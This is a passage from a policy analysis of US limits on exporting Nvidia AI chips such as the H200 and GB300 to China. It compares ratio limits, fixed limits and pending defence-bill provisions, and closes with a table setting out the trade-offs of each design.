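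American purchases of an ageing chip level off, so its export ceiling does too. If American customers had bought 1,700,000 H200s by the end of 2025 and bought another 50,000 in 2026, the ceiling would rise only from 850,000 to 875,000. Once Nvidia had exported that many, it could sell almost no more under the limit.

The same percentage allows more exports when Americans are still buying the chip in large numbers. McGuire estimates that extending BIS's 50 percent limit to the GB300, a product in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, could allow the sale of 2.5 million GB300s to China in 2027, which implies American purchases of about 5 million. He estimates that China would then install over 1,000 percent more AI computing power that year than if it relied on its own chips, compared with 250 percent more in 2026 from 1 million H200s.

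Even if a GB300 were only as powerful as a B200, 2.5 million of them would have 5.7 times the computing power of 1 million H200s. The January rule doesn't allow GB300 exports, because Blackwell chips are above its TPP threshold. McGuire worries that officials could later raise the threshold and keep the ratio, which would then look like an established safeguard.

Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* (July 2025) describes the choice of threshold as one between "freeze-in-place" and "sliding scale". A frozen threshold keeps the same chips out of China permanently. A sliding scale allows better American chips in as Chinese ones improve, so that Nvidia can compete with Huawei. Rhodium Group points out that this would give Beijing another reason to support its own chipmakers, since each advance would force Washington to relax its controls.

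With both a sliding threshold and a ratio limit, each new chip generation would get its own allowance, and the older allowances would never expire. The ratio does have one advantage over a fixed limit in a chip's early months. US sales of a new chip start at zero, so China's access always lags behind them, whereas a fixed limit would allow its full amount on the first day.

But a fixed limit does not rise when American demand surges, while a ratio limit rises automatically. Officials could still raise a fixed limit deliberately through an annual review, like the one BIS planned for the AI Diffusion Rule's country allocations.

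### Whether to allow the sales

McGuire prefers a limit of zero, which would also be the easiest to check, because any licensed shipment would be a breach and nobody would need a US sales figure. He argues that the sales bring modest gains to a few American chip companies and substantial military and economic risks to the country. IFP also argued in 2025 that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so the factory capacity for 1.3 million H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip, could have produced chips for American and allied buyers instead.

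ITIF thinks a ban would help China. It argues that without American competition, Huawei would get customers and money to improve its chips. Sales to China would fund Nvidia's research and keep Chinese programmers on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which is hard to leave. ITIF adds that the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip, and that electricity limits AI development more than chips do. It objects to the government taking 25 percent of the sales because that makes American chips less competitive.

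Both sides have a problem with the evidence. ITIF argues that China has a surplus of computing power and does not need the H200, but also that Chinese companies want it badly enough to remain dependent on Nvidia. Beijing's behaviour is a bigger problem for the dependence argument, because American sales can't keep Chinese companies on Nvidia's software if their own government blocks the chips. Beijing told companies not to buy Nvidia chips in September 2025, soon after Washington had allowed H20 sales, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for its approval in November 2026.

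Because of the same restrictions, the increases that McGuire projected have not happened. IFP's argument about factory capacity is also weaker for the H200, because Nvidia already had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. The argument would apply fully to chips that factories had not yet made.

On balance, the recent evidence weakens ITIF's prediction more than McGuire's, since the dependence argument requires Beijing's cooperation, which Beijing has withheld. If Beijing opened the market, the volume limit would matter much more than it has so far. Supporters of the sales also have a reason to want a limit that people can check, because the weak safeguards are one of the best arguments for a ban.

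### Bills before Congress

Congress is close to ruling out the GB300 scenario for a while. On December 8, 2026, negotiators released the text of the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). As AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports, it includes three bills on chips and chipmaking machines:

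| Bill | What it would change | Status on December 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | In the defence bill; final votes pending |
| Chip Security Act | Requires checks on whether exported chips have gone to prohibited places | In the defence bill; final votes pending |
| Match Act | Tightens controls on chipmaking equipment | In the defence bill; final votes pending |
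| GAIN AI Act | Would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones | Left out of the previous year's defence bill |

Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) says the text was due to go to the House Rules Committee on December 9 and then to both chambers for a final vote. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the controls within days. The president would then have to sign the bill.

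Senator Jim Banks had the AI Overwatch Act added to the Senate's version of the NDAA in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the provisions (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026). The last obstacle in Congress was Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, who agreed to the three bills on December 3.

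Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, notes that the H200 is a generation older than Blackwell and that Washington still allows its sale case by case. The ratio limit would therefore still apply to H200 sales under the AI Overwatch Act. If the act took effect in December 2026, the ban on Blackwell sales would last until at least June 2028. If BIS then applied the 50 percent ratio to Blackwell chips, the ceiling would be very high from the start because Americans would have kept buying them during the ban.

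The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a security mechanism for chips in foreign countries. Possible mechanisms include location signals and "periodic on-site audits". In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that any one mechanism would satisfy the bill, and that "periodic" does not mean random. Rehman has no legal training, but the point about timing is sound, because a data centre that knows when inspectors will come can return diverted chips before they arrive.

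The GAIN AI Act would instead have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting to China. The Senate included it in its defence bill for fiscal 2026, but negotiators dropped it in December 2025. BIS then borrowed its main idea for the January rule's certification on American orders. A US-first requirement doesn't need a sales total. A buyer whose order arrives late has a strong reason to complain, but can't easily tell whether exports to China caused the delay.

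### Comparing the designs

The most practical option is to combine a ratio with a fixed limit in TPP and allow whichever is lower. Suppose BIS set the fixed limit for the H200 at the equivalent of 500,000 chips. The ratio would allow that many if Nvidia's US base were at least 1 million, and on the earlier assumptions the chance of that is better than 95 percent. BIS could enforce the fixed limit from its own records, and would need an exact US figure only for a chip with low American sales, such as the MI325X. Nvidia would lose potential sales of perhaps 250,000 chips if the ratio alone would have allowed 750,000.

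| Design | What BIS must know | Who can check it | Main way to evade it | Cost to firms | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present ratio limit | US base and exports | BIS | Put the wrong chips in the US base | Little secrecy lost | Levels off for old chips; grows with sales of new ones |
| Ratio with a late or rounded US base | The same | BIS and the public, approximately | The same, but outsiders may notice | Some secrecy, mainly for new chips | The same |
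| Ratio with an accountant's report | The same, plus buyers' records | The accountant and BIS | Use a lenient accountant or definition | Fees; little secrecy lost | The same |
| Ratio with a cryptographic proof | The same, plus buyers' commitments | Anyone, if the inputs are true | Commit to false numbers | A new reporting system; almost no secrecy lost | The same |
| Fixed total in TPP | Exports and unused licences | BIS, and the public if BIS posts the total | Smuggling; exports through other countries | Sellers compete for one allowance | Constant until BIS changes it |
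| Fixed number per customer | Exports and who owns each buyer | BIS | Front companies; resale | Large buyers get fewer chips | Total grows with the number of buyers |
| Ratio of installed computing power | Chips at every site, in both countries | BIS for American companies; nobody reliably for China | Report idle or retired chips as installed | Heavy reporting; less freedom to build abroad | Moves with every installation and retirement |
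| Lower of a ratio and a fixed total | Exports, and a rough minimum for the US base | BIS, and the public if BIS posts the total | Smuggling; false US sales only when the base is small | Some lost sales; little secrecy lost | Grows with US sales, then stops at the fixed total |
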